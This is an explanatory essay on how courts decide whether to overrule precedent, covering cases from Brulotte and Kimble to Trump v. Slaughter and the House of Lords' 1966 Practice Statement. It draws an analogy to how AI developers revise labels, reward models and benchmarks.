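# When to Overrule: Stability and Error Correction in Court Precedent and in AI Evaluation Standards

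## Precedent, overruling and their counterparts in AI development

A precedent is a past court decision that later courts treat as a rule or example for similar cases. Under stare decisis, courts follow precedents even when the current judges would have decided differently. This practice is central to common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, where a court's ruling on a disputed point of law becomes part of the law. Following precedent lets people plan around past rulings, but it also preserves some mistakes. Courts that readily overrule precedents, declaring them no longer law, correct more mistakes but disrupt more plans. AI developers face a similar choice when they find flaws in the recorded judgments, scoring models and tests they use to train and compare AI systems. They can keep using a flawed standard, or change it and disrupt the work built on it.

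### How one decision becomes a rule

The Thys Company sold hop-picking machines to farmers in Washington State for a flat sum and then charged a royalty of at least $500 a season for using them. All the patents in the machines had expired by 1957, but the licenses continued, and two farmers refused to pay. In *Brulotte v. Thys Co* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a patent owner cannot collect royalties for use of an invention after the patent has expired.

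Decades later, that ruling decided a dispute about a toy. Stephen Kimble held a patent on a glove that shoots foam string, letting the wearer play Spider-Man. He sued Marvel over a similar product, and they settled, with Marvel buying the patent for about half a million dollars plus 3% of future sales, with no end date. Neither side knew of *Brulotte* when they signed. Marvel later discovered it and asked a federal court to confirm that it could stop paying when the patent expired in 2010. Marvel won at every level, finally at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015).

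The ruling in *Brulotte*, a case about hop-picking machines, carried over to *Kimble*, a case about a toy. A ruling is the court's answer to the disputed legal question. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes this binding part of a judgment, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*, from the other remarks, which later courts may ignore. Judges rarely state the ruling in a single official sentence, so later courts have to work out how general it is. The entry gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. A ruling against the manufacturer might cover beverages, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The scope of *Brulotte* was open to similar doubt, because Thys had kept its patents and licensed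 their use, whereas Kimble had sold his outright. Nobody in *Kimble* argued that this difference mattered, so the old ruling applied.

### Following, distinguishing and overruling

The lower courts ruled against Kimble because vertical stare decisis requires a court to follow the decisions of the courts above it. The Supreme Court ruled against him for a different reason. The appeals court in his case called the *Brulotte* rule counterintuitive but still applied it. Another federal appeals court had criticized the rule more harshly in *Scheiber v. Dolby*. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002), that court rejected the economics behind *Brulotte* but applied it anyway, because a lower court cannot overrule the Supreme Court, however dubious the reasoning looks.

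Horizontal stare decisis, a court's practice of following its own past decisions, is looser than vertical stare decisis. The Supreme Court could have overruled *Brulotte* in 2015, but six justices chose not to.

A court that dislikes a precedent can also distinguish it, declining to apply it because the new case differs in a relevant way. Lower courts may do this too. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Brulotte* in *Aronson v. Quick Point Pencil Co* (1979). Jane Aronson had applied for a patent on a keyholder and licensed the design to a manufacturer for 5% of sales, falling to 2.5% if no patent was granted within five years. No patent was granted, and the manufacturer paid the lower rate for another 14 years before asking the courts to release it from the contract. The Supreme Court refused. *Brulotte* forbade patent owners to use a patent's bargaining power to extend royalties beyond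 its term, but the parties had agreed on the 2.5% rate for the case in which there was no patent. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but found the line harder to draw than his colleagues did, because the pending application might have helped Aronson negotiate the whole contract, including the reduced rate.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court that distinguishes an earlier case may only narrow the earlier ruling by adding a condition to it, and the narrowed ruling must still support the result of that case. *Aronson* stays within these limits because the hop farmers would still win under a rule confined to royalties negotiated by someone who already held a patent.

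Overruling removes the precedent altogether. In *Albrecht* (1968), a case about newspaper carriers, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a supplier who caps the price its dealers may charge automatically breaks antitrust law. A gas station operator named Barkat Khan later relied on that rule against his supplier. The appeals court thought *Albrecht* had been unsound from the start but followed it. In *State Oil Co. v. Khan* (1997), the Supreme Court said the appeals court had been right to do so, because only the Supreme Court could overrule its own precedents, and then overruled *Albrecht*. Courts would now examine each price cap for its actual effect on competition, so some could still be unlawful.

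### The strength of stare decisis

Stare decisis would have very little effect if judges followed only the precedents they agreed with. Kornhauser (1989), in *An Economic Perspective on Stare Decisis*, describes the practice as a paradox because it requires a court to adhere to a decision it believes is wrong. The majority in *Kimble* likewise wrote that respecting precedent means "sticking to some wrong decisions."

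Stare decisis can therefore be stronger or weaker. Its strength is how much a court needs, beyond being persuaded that a decision was wrong, before it will overrule. At zero strength, a court overrules as soon as it is persuaded of the error. At the other extreme, no showing is enough, as when a lower court faces a higher court's ruling. Courts reviewing their own decisions fall in between, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes enormous variation among them; some require the old decision to be "clearly" or "plainly" wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court requires a "special justification" beyond the error itself, and judges weigh several factors in deciding whether they have one. Kozel's *Special Justifications* uses "strength" in much the same sense, for the showing needed to rebut the presumption of deference, and separates it from a precedent's scope, which is the range of propositions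 it settles. Distinguishing a precedent is an argument about scope, so a court can do it without addressing strength.

In *Kimble*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied a high bar for overruling precedent. It saw no error in Kimble's economic argument that royalties paid after a patent expires are often harmless or even good for competition, but it declined to overrule *Brulotte*. *Brulotte* interpreted a statute, so Congress could change the rule, and it concerned patents and contracts, where people are especially likely to have planned around the law. The bar was lower in *Khan* because Congress had left the courts to develop antitrust law. It is lowest in constitutional cases because only the Court can readily correct its mistakes there, as it repeated in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) when it overruled a 1935 precedent on the president's power to fire officials.

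Precedent can matter even when the earlier court made no error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, some legal questions have more than one acceptable answer. Once a court has chosen one, a later court that would have chosen another still has to follow it. The *Kimble* majority therefore went slightly too far in writing that stare decisis matters only when it sustains incorrect decisions, because correct ones need no support. Questions with several acceptable answers matter a good deal in AI development, where two careful people can often prefer different answers.

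### Two ways to be wrong

A court that reconsiders a precedent can err by keeping a bad rule or by discarding a good one. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes the Supreme Court's difficulty as maintaining stability while correcting decisions that rest on faulty reasoning or outdated facts. Judges must infer whether a rule is good or bad from arguments and some evidence, both of which can mislead.

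The harm done by applying a wrong rule or standard, called its error cost, recurs for as long as the rule lasts. If Kimble was right, *Brulotte* blocks useful bargains, such as a low royalty over a long period for a company that cannot afford a high one now. How much harm this does depends on how easily people can get around the rule. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that parties could set a royalty of 10% of sales during the 20-year patent term and spread the payments over 40 years. Justice Harlan, the lone dissenter in *Brulotte*, had written that if Thys could get the same money by redrafting its contracts, the decision was "not only wrong, but conspicuously ineffectual." A bad rule that is easy to avoid reflects poorly on the court that made it, but keeping it does fairly little harm because people can avoid it.

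Discarding a good rule also has an error cost, because a worse rule replaces it. It destroys reliance interests too, meaning what people or institutions stand to lose because they planned on the old rule lasting. Marvel argued that some companies had left end dates out of their licenses because they assumed *Brulotte* supplied one, so overruling it would revive payments on long-expired patents. The justices admitted that they did not know how many such licenses existed. Reexamining a question also has a decision cost, which is the time and effort it takes. Courts can apply *Brulotte* quickly by checking whether the contract charges for use after the patent expires. Kimble wanted courts to study the market in each case, which the majority expected to be expensive and unpredictable.

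Reliance can also favor overruling a precedent. Kimble and Marvel had signed a contract with no end date, and *Brulotte* cut it short. The three dissenters in *Kimble* counted such disrupted contracts among their reasons to overrule *Brulotte*.

The more strongly a court adheres to stare decisis, the less likely it is to discard a good rule and the more likely it is to keep a bad one. Better evidence about which rules are bad would reduce both mistakes, but with the same evidence, a court can make one less likely only by making the other more likely. Even a correct decision to overrule disrupts the plans of people who relied on the bad rule.

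### Labels, reward models and benchmarks

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This training alone does not make its answers helpful or safe, so developers train it further on judgments about which outputs are good. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Suppose a user asks a model for help writing to a colleague whose father has died, and the model produces two drafts. A person reads both, with the developer's written guidelines at hand, and records that the second is better. That record is a label, which is a judgment on one item, such as which answer is better or what the correct answer is. Developers collect many labels, and some now come from other AI models instead of people.

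No one could label every output that a model will ever produce. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that takes an output and computes a score for it. In the usual setup, the gap between two scores corresponds to the chance that a labeler would prefer one output to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each draft a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring draft about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded labels as closely as possible. The reward model can then score drafts that no person has read. The developer has the language model write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

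A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It might be a thousand exam questions with an answer key, scored by the share a model gets right. Because the tasks stay fixed, this month's results can be compared with last year's.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares precedent to training data in general. The step-by-step matching below goes further and is only an analogy.

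| Step | What plays the part of precedent | Who plans around it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling | Past labels, and guidelines written after hard cases | Labelers who have learned the guidelines; teams that train on the data |
| Reward modeling | The scores, which extend old labels to new outputs | Engineers who tune later training to those scores |
| Training the language model | The behavior that training has rewarded so far | Businesses and users who have built products or habits on it |
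| Benchmarking | The tasks, the answer key and the scoring rule | Developers with score targets; researchers comparing new results with old; buyers choosing a model |

The legal moves also have rough counterparts in AI development. A labeler who applies a guideline despite thinking it mistaken is in much the same position as the appeals court in *Kimble*. A developer reviewing its own guideline is closer to the Supreme Court. Suppose the guideline favors short answers. If the developer adds an exception for medical questions, it has distinguished the old labels. If it discards them and retrains the reward model on new ones, it has overruled them. For benchmarks, the nearest equivalent to overruling is deprecation, a public notice that people should no longer use all or part of a benchmark or dataset. A reward model produces only a number when it extends old labels to a new output, whereas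 a judge who extends a precedent to new facts normally gives reasons that other people can read and attack.

The weight a past judgment deserves depends on the kind of authority it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which it was made are good reason to believe it correct, and practical authority if it helps to make the law what it is. An answer key in arithmetic has only theoretical authority. If it gives 54 for seven times eight, it is wrong, and anyone can show that. The label on the condolence message is closer to having practical authority, because a developer who asks more people, or more experienced ones, only gets more labels.

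AI developers face the question of when to overrule because many evaluation judgments cannot be checked against an independent answer. Past judgments then become the standard, and a developer who suspects the standard is wrong has little to test it with except more judgments.

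## The tests courts apply before they overrule

A challenger who asks the U.S. Supreme Court to overrule a precedent without offering a "special justification" will probably lose. Molony, in *Taking Another Look at the Call on the Field*, cites *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), a copyright case in which the challenger argued only that an earlier ruling was mistaken, and the Court declined to revisit it. When recent majorities do overrule, according to Howe's *Overturning precedent on the Roberts court*, they first explain why the old decision was wrong and then ask whether they should keep it anyway under stare decisis.

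The justices have never settled what counts as a special justification. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), a property case, the Court listed the quality of the old decision's reasoning, its consistency with other decisions, the workability of its rule, and reliance on it. *Dobbs*, the 2022 abortion decision, added the nature of the error and the effect on other areas of law. Other opinions discuss a precedent's age, or changes in the world since the Court decided it. The Congressional Research Service found it hard to predict when the Court will overrule, partly because the Court has not given a complete list of factors or said how much weight each one gets.

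### The four factors in Trump v. Slaughter

President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt cited none of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the executor. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the President, but the justices held that Congress could protect FTC members from dismissal because the agency's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial." Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

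In March 2025, President Trump fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A trial court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. The appeals court refused to suspend that order because *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) was directly on point, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the President by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

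Chief Justice Roberts spent most of the majority opinion on the Constitution. He concluded that all executive power belongs to one President, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. Stare decisis fills about four of the opinion's 36 pages. Roberts first argued that later cases had left almost nothing to overrule, and then wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it." In his view, all four factors from *Knick* favored overruling, while Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that all four favored keeping the precedent.

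A court can reach a defensible result by a bad argument, so the quality of a decision's reasoning is a separate question from its result. Roberts called *Humphrey's Executor* a result in search of a rationale. He wrote that the FTC investigates companies and takes them to court, and that these powers are still executive when labeled "quasi." He quoted Justice Jackson, who wrote in 1952 that judges draw the word over their confusion like a bedspread over an unmade bed. Sotomayor replied that the term was older than the 1935 decision. Courts were using "quasi-judicial" by the early 19th century for specialist officers whose work resembled a judge's, and James Madison had argued in 1789 that such officers raise distinct questions about removal.

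To judge consistency, the justices ask whether a precedent still fits related decisions. Roberts counted one later case in which the Court had applied *Humphrey's Executor* to protect an official, a 1958 case about a member of a body that only decided war compensation claims. In 1976 the Court treated bringing enforcement lawsuits as executive work, and in 1983 it said the same of making detailed rules under a statute. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) conceded that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 and 2020 the Court refused to extend the precedent to new kinds of agency. Sotomayor read the same cases as support for the precedent. *Morrison* upheld job protection for an independent prosecutor. The 2010 case accepted one layer of protection for the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the 2020 case concerned an agency with a single director.

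Both accounts of these cases are largely accurate, because Roberts was describing the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor* and Sotomayor was describing its result. The Court had abandoned the idea that the FTC exercises no executive power, but until 2026 it had never held that a president could fire an FTC commissioner at will. A court that wants to overrule a precedent can also create the inconsistency itself, by narrowing the precedent in several cases and then citing those cases against it.

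A rule is workable if courts can understand it and apply it predictably. In *Janus* (2018), for example, the Court overruled a 1977 decision that had let public-sector unions charge non-members for the cost of bargaining but not for political activity. The majority complained that nobody could draw that line precisely. In *Slaughter*, Roberts listed competing readings of *Humphrey's Executor*. It might protect every agency run by a board, only boards balanced between the parties, only agencies with a little executive power, or only those that closely resemble the FTC of 1935.

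Sotomayor answered that Congress had applied the rule for 90 years without difficulty, and that lower courts began to disagree only recently, after emergency orders in which the Supreme Court had stopped honoring the precedent. The law professor Peter Shane makes a similar charge in The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris*, though he dates the Court's campaign against the precedent to 2010. The four judicial opinions that Roberts cited for the competing readings all come from 2024 and 2025, which lends Sotomayor and Shane some support.

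Sotomayor also wanted to compare how workable the old rule and its replacement are. The majority left open whether presidents may fire Tax Court judges, and it did not say what happens to lower-ranking officers and civil servants. It suggested that the Federal Reserve might be a historical exception, and in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the protection for the Reserve's governors. Sotomayor asked how closely another agency would have to resemble the Reserve to qualify. Judges have had 90 years to find where the old rule is unclear and no time to do the same for the new one, so an inquiry that examines only the old rule favors overruling.

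### Why Congress's reliance did not count

Reliance is the factor most likely to favor keeping a precedent, and Slaughter's lawyers stressed it. Congress had designed agencies and given them great power on the understanding that presidents could not fire their leaders at will. Sotomayor gave examples from 1935, the year of the precedent. Within weeks of the decision, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to embody the ruling. Congress had also been advised to wait for the decision before settling the tenure of the Federal Reserve's governors, and it confirmed their protection after witnesses assured it that the ruling gave ample legal grounds.

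Roberts did not deny that Congress had relied on the precedent, but he argued that this kind of reliance deserved no protection. He wrote that an agency insulated from the President is still exposed to politics, because Congress gains influence over it as the President loses influence. Congress had therefore relied on *Humphrey's Executor* "in taking more power for itself," which was not one of the "legitimate" reliance interests that the Court's precedents protect. He compared the claim to adverse possession, the property rule under which someone who occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner, and wrote that no branch can acquire another branch's constitutional power that way.

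He added in a footnote that Congress's attachment to independent agencies mattered, if at all, only to severability, the question of whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down one part. As for citizens and businesses, he thought the reliance that counted was the American people's interest in their constitutional liberties, which depend on knowing whom to blame when officials misuse power.

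Sotomayor replied that none of the severability cases had overruled a precedent, so they were not evidence about reliance. In *Hilton* (1991), the Court had said that stare decisis has "added force" when a legislature has acted on an earlier decision. She added that companies and ordinary people had also arranged their affairs on the assumption that expertise, and not only political favor, would guide some government decisions. She objected mainly to the word "legitimate." If the majority meant that Congress should not have relied on *Humphrey's Executor* because the decision was wrong, she wrote, "it gets *stare decisis* backwards."

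That objection is hard to answer, because if nobody can legitimately rely on a wrong decision, reliance can never be a reason to keep one. The comparison with land suggests a narrower argument: a branch of government deserves no protection for plans that depend on holding another branch's power. On that view, a company that signed a contract under a mistaken precedent would still have a claim to protection. The argument is compatible with *Hilton*, which concerned the meaning of a statute and not the division of power between branches. But it does not address the businesses and citizens Sotomayor described. Roberts answered that they are better off under an accountable President, which is a reason to prefer the new rule but does not account for the disruption of changing to it.

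Congress may also find it difficult to repair the arrangement. It can take back the powers it gave these agencies, but Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, expected a president to veto such a law. According to the Congressional Research Service, he concluded that Congress might need enough votes to override the veto. Both Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers to agencies the President controlled.

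### Justice Thomas's alternative

Justice Thomas would dispense with most of this inquiry. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), he argued that a court should ask only whether a precedent is "demonstrably erroneous." If it is, the court should overrule it without considering policy reasons for keeping it, including reliance. He wrote that weighing such factors might have made sense in a common-law system, but that the federal system is different. On this view, federal judges interpret laws that other people wrote. A judge who knowingly applies a mistaken reading replaces the words of the Constitution or statute with the judge's own, and has no authority to do that even if people have planned around the mistake.

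Thomas's rule still leaves room for precedent. He accepts that a legal text can have more than one permissible reading, and he would let a court keep an earlier permissible reading even if the current judges prefer another. He would require the court to overrule a decision only when it is clearly wrong, meaning that its reading is impermissible. The four-factor test, by contrast, can preserve a clear error if enough people depend on it.

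Molony notes that Chief Justice Roberts, by contrast, has described stare decisis as a "principle of policy" that requires balancing, and has voted accordingly. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), a sales tax case, he dissented when the Court overruled its older decisions, even though he thought those decisions were wrong. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), he cast the deciding vote, based on stare decisis alone, to keep two precedents on how far courts should defer to an agency's reading of its own rules.

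The difficulty with Thomas's test is that experienced judges disagree about which precedents are "demonstrably" wrong. *Humphrey's Executor* was unanimous in 1935, and Shane points out in The Regulatory Review that five of the nine justices had also been on the Court nine years earlier when it decided *Myers v. United States*, the precedent on which the *Slaughter* majority chiefly relied. In 2026, six justices thought the 1935 decision plainly wrong and three thought it plainly right. Because Thomas's test leaves out reliance, its result depends entirely on that judgment about error. Thomas also joined the part of Roberts's opinion that went through the four factors, so the Court did not have to choose between the two approaches in *Slaughter*.

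### Can the factors be argued either way?

An unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *The Thrust and Parry of Stare Decisis in the Roberts Court*, argues that the usual factors constrain judges very little. Its method comes from Karl Llewellyn, a legal scholar who showed that almost every maxim for interpreting statutes has a plausible opposite. The note sets out six pairs of opposing maxims for stare decisis.

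Age is the simplest of these tests. In *Citizens United* (2010), a campaign-finance case, Justice Kennedy cited the rise of the internet as a reason to discard a precedent from 1990. In *Evans v. Michigan* (2013), the Court kept its rules on retrying defendants partly because they had stood the test of time. Workability can also support either side. In *Kisor*, Justice Gorsuch complained that deference to agencies let the meaning of a regulation change with each new administration, while Justice Kagan thought this flexibility was useful because it let expert agencies respond to changing circumstances. On the quality of reasoning, the justices broadly agree that an error must be egregious, but they have not adopted a way to measure how egregious it is. They do not treat disagreement among nine well-informed judges as evidence that an error is not egregious, though one might expect them to.

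A judge can also avoid the factors by redescribing the precedent. In *Seila Law*, a 2020 case about an agency with a single director, Roberts wrote that *Humphrey's Executor* had protected expert agencies led by a group. The note points out that the 1935 opinion never used the word "group" or "multimember." That description let Roberts rule against the agency without overruling anything. Six years later, the agency before the Court was led by a group, and Roberts relied instead on the 1935 Court's statement that the FTC exercised no executive power.

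The note limits its claim to borderline cases, and accepts that precedent often controls when a new dispute falls squarely within it. Even so, one side's argument can be better than the other's. For example, a reader can check the disagreement in *Slaughter* over whether lower courts had struggled for decades or only recently. Judges also sometimes find that the factors do not support the result they would otherwise prefer, as Roberts's votes in *Wayfair* and *Kisor* show. The lack of weights for the factors is a more serious problem than the paired arguments. A majority could concede that reliance on a precedent is enormous and still overrule it because the reasoning was poor, and the test does not rule this out.

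### The House of Lords and the 1966 Practice Statement

Until 2009 Britain's highest court was the House of Lords, where senior judges known as law lords heard appeals. In *London Street Tramways v London County Council* (1898), a tram company wanted to reargue a point that the House had settled four years earlier, about how to value a tramway that a local authority was buying. The law lords refused to hear the argument. They held that a decision of the House on a question of law was final and that only Parliament could change it. Lord Halsbury admitted that this might cause hardship in some cases, but he thought the hardship minor compared with the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting litigants reopen every question, which would leave people unsure of their dealings and the country without a final court.

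The rule, the strongest form of horizontal stare decisis, lasted 68 years. Under it, law lords who disliked a precedent could only distinguish it or wait for legislation. On 26 July 1966, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, read out a short Practice Statement on behalf of all the law lords. They would still treat the House's decisions as "normally binding," but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so." They explained that following precedent too rigidly can cause injustice in a particular case and hold back the development of the law. They promised to bear in mind the danger of retrospectively upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. The statement did not change how precedent bound lower courts.

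On its face, "when it appears right" is a weaker requirement than a special justification, but the law lords used the power sparingly. In *Jones v Secretary of State for Social Services* (1972), four of the seven judges thought that a five-year-old decision on injury benefits was wrong, but one of the four would not overrule it, so it stood. A year later, in *Knuller v DPP*, the House considered a 1961 decision that had recognized a crime of conspiracy to corrupt public morals. Lord Reid had dissented from that decision and still thought it was wrong, but he voted to keep it. He explained that the House needed "some very good reason" to overrule, beyond believing that an earlier decision was wrong.

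When the House did depart from precedent, it usually had such a reason. In *British Railways Board v Herrington* (1972), a six-year-old boy wandered through a broken fence and was severely burned on an electrified railway line. Under a 1929 decision, landowners owed trespassers, including children, almost no duty of care. The law lords replaced that rule with a duty of common humanity. In *Miliangos v George Frank* (1975), they abandoned the rule that English courts could award damages only in sterling, which they had reaffirmed in 1961. Exchange rates had since begun to float, and a foreign seller could lose heavily if the pound fell before judgment. The quickest reversal came in *R v Shivpuri* (1986), when the House overruled its own decision of the year before on attempted crimes. Lord Bridge, who had been in the earlier majority, wrote that a serious error is best corrected soon.

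In *Horton v Sadler* (2006), Lord Bingham said that the House had used the power "rarely and sparingly" over the previous 40 years. The UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House in 2009, adopted the Practice Statement. In *Knauer v Ministry of Justice* (2016), it changed the way courts calculate damages after a fatal accident, but warned that it should be very cautious about accepting invitations to use the power.

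### How often the U.S. Supreme Court overrules

Published counts of how often the U.S. Supreme Court overrules precedent vary because they measure different things. Adler's *Still the Stare Decisis Court (At Least For Now)* uses three measures: the number of cases that overrule something, the number of precedents overruled, and the number of decisions that "alter" precedent. One case can overrule several precedents, as *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) did when it required unanimous juries in state criminal trials and overruled two. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* finds 236 overruling cases among 29,202 rulings from the Court's founding through the term that ended in 2025. Its breakdown of the overruled decisions by how long they lasted totals 292. They stood for about 29 years on average, and those overruled in the 20 most recent terms stood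 for about 38.

Comparisons between chief justices often use "precedent alteration," a measure from the Supreme Court Database, which legal scholars maintain. The Vindicator's *The Roberts Court hasn't steamrolled over precedents* (2025) reports the averages in the table below, through the term that ended in 2024. Wake Up To Politics' *How Often Does the Supreme Court Overturn Precedent?* (2026) gives the same four figures but describes them as precedents overturned per term, so the unit is not entirely certain.

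The Court's caseload has shrunk over the same period, giving it fewer opportunities to overrule. Howe cites lawyer and political scientist Adam Feldman's 2022 count of the average number of majority opinions in argued cases. The last column is the first set of figures divided by the second.

| Chief Justice | Precedent alterations per term | Majority opinions per term | Alterations per 100 opinions |
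|---|---|---|---|
| Warren (1953–69) | 3.1 | no figure | no figure |
| Burger (1969–86) | 3.4 | 131.5 | 2.6 |
| Rehnquist (1986–2005) | 2.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 |
| Roberts (2005–) | 1.6 | 65.6 | 2.4 |

The Roberts Court has altered precedent about half as often per term as the Burger Court did, but the three courts have done so at almost the same rate per case. By this measure, the smaller caseload accounts for nearly all of the decline, though the last column is approximate because the two sets of figures cover slightly different years.

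Pew Research Center uses a stricter definition, under which a majority must declare the old decision overruled or use equivalent language. By this count, 2.1% of cases overruled a precedent in the 1965–1984 terms, 2.0% in the 1985–2004 terms and 1.4% in the 2005–2024 terms. The Roberts Court does look more restrained here, even per case, with 21 overruling cases out of 1,471.

The term that ended in summer 2026 added two more overruling cases, *Slaughter* and *NRSC v. FEC*, according to Wake Up To Politics. *NRSC*, decided on the last day of the term, overruled a 2001 decision allowing limits on what political parties spend in coordination with their candidates (Morrison, 2026, *John Roberts*). That makes 23 overruling cases in 21 terms, or about 1.1 a term. For the latest term, Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* counts 57 argued cases with written opinions, while the National Governors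 Association's *2025-2026 U.S. Supreme Court Term* counts about 68 decisions. The Roberts Court's overall share of overruling cases is 1.5% with either number.

Whether the pace has changed recently depends on where one divides the period. Adler compared the years before and after 2020, when the Court gained its sixth conservative justice, and found no increase on any of the three measures. A study cited by Wake Up To Politics found 2.2 overruled precedents a term between 2017 and 2024, above the Roberts Court's average. The two findings are compatible because *Janus*, *Wayfair*, *Knick* and *Ramos* were all decided between 2018 and 2020. Adler also found that every overruling he could classify since 2020 had moved the law in a conservative direction, whereas earlier ones had gone both ways.

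Critics of the Roberts Court tend to point to the importance of its overrulings. Morrison lists at least ten major areas in which the Court has overturned the law since 2005, but some of his examples, such as the 2024 ruling on presidential immunity, overruled no Supreme Court precedent. The study cited by Wake Up To Politics used front-page coverage in the *New York Times* as a proxy for importance. Overrulings reached the front page 61% of the time under Warren, 28% under Burger, 42% under Rehnquist and 41% under Roberts.

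All these counts leave out precedents that the Court weakens without overruling. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the majority said it was only updating a 1986 framework for judging racial discrimination in electoral maps, but Justice Kagan accused it of overturning the framework and calling that an update. The counts can also record a change late. In 2025, KVIA reported, Chief Justice Roberts told an audience at Georgetown University's law school that people misunderstood how seldom his Court overrules. Ten days later the Court let the firing of two senior labor officials stand, despite *Humphrey's Executor*. It later let Slaughter's firing stand too, in a short order that a critic in Harvard Law School's *Evaluating Supreme Court's 2025-26 term* says effectively wiped out the precedent without explanation. The counts don't record *Humphrey's Executor* as overruled until June 2026.

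## Reliance on settled rules and ways to soften a change

In *National Bellas Hess* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could not make a mail-order company collect tax on sales to its residents unless the company had outlets or sales representatives there. The mail-order industry grew dramatically over the next 25 years. When North Dakota challenged the rule in *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992), the justices conceded that they might have decided the question differently if it were new. They kept the rule partly because sellers had invested expecting it to last and partly because states might otherwise demand tax for past years.

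The Court dropped the rule in *Wayfair* in 2018. The South Dakota law in that case did not apply to earlier sales, so the sellers lost their advantage but owed the state no back taxes.

### What people lose when a rule changes

*In Search of Lost Reliance* (2026), an article by Brian Roberts, a law student, sets out the four kinds of reliance identified by Kozel, a law professor. One of them, specific reliance, means acting on a rule, for example by signing a contract or building a business. Professional baseball is the best-known American example. In *Federal Baseball* (1922), the Supreme Court exempted the sport from antitrust law because it considered the teams' travel between states only incidental to the games. The justices later refused to exempt boxing or football, but they kept the exemption for baseball. When they upheld it in 1953, they pointed out that the business had developed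 for 30 years on the understanding that antitrust law did not apply to it.

Governmental reliance arises when legislatures and officials build on a ruling. In *Dickerson* (2000), the Court kept *Miranda*, the decision that requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them, because the warnings had become part of routine police work. Such reliance does not always save a precedent. In *Arizona v. Gant* (2009), the Court abandoned a broad rule on car searches that instructors had taught police officers for more than 25 years.

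Courts also build on their own rulings, which Kozel calls doctrinal reliance. Justice Kagan objected on this ground when the Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision on how judges should treat federal agencies' readings of the law. She said the justices had used *Chevron* to uphold an agency at least 70 times and lower courts had applied it in thousands of cases. Societal reliance, the hardest kind to define precisely, is the effect of a precedent on how people understand their rights, their government and their country.

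A change also burdens people who never relied on the old rule. Lawyers and officials have to learn the new one, legislators may have to rewrite statutes, and it can take several more lawsuits to find out what the new rule means. Kozel points out in *Precedent and Reliance* (2013) that even a legislator who saw the change coming still has to draft a new law.

Not every loss from a court decision is a reliance cost. Varsava (2023), in *Precedent, Reliance, and Dobbs*, gives the example of a ruling in favor of a business that pollutes the air. The ruling harms the neighbors whether or not they had a right to clean air before. But if an earlier decision had recognized that right, they may have made plans around it, and the court has now upset plans that it encouraged. Varsava thinks this is unfair as well as harmful, so the neighbors have a claim on the court that other people with similar losses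 lack.

### Is it reasonable to rely on a precedent?

Varsava's argument depends on people being entitled to rely on precedent, and Kozel doubts that they are. The Supreme Court regularly says that stare decisis is not "an inexorable command." In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), it counted 33 constitutional decisions it had overruled, in whole or in part, over the previous 20 terms. Kozel compares the Court to a person who announces a plan, warns that she may change her mind, and describes the many times she has done so before. If she does, listeners who took precautions need no compensation, and any others were either careless or gambling.

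On this view, people should treat the risk of overruling as homeowners treat storms, by buying insurance, or as investors treat currency swings, by buying derivatives. A company that arranges its affairs to exploit a favorable tax ruling takes the risk that the ruling will be overturned. If the court keeps a bad rule to protect that company, the public bears the loss instead.

The argument for keeping precedents because people rely on them is circular. How far people can reasonably rely on a precedent depends on how likely the court is to keep it, which depends partly on how much weight the court gives to reliance. Kornhauser observed that nobody would plan on rules lasting in a legal system without stare decisis. People therefore come to expect rules to last if courts protect reliance, and hedge if courts don't, so their expectations can't show which practice is better.

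Varsava replies that judges bear some responsibility when they upset people's plans, because they created the expectations behind those plans by inviting people to rely on their decisions. Judges announce in public that they follow precedent, and they praise the practice because it lets people plan. She compares precedents to promises, which people can reasonably count on even though everyone knows that promises are sometimes broken.

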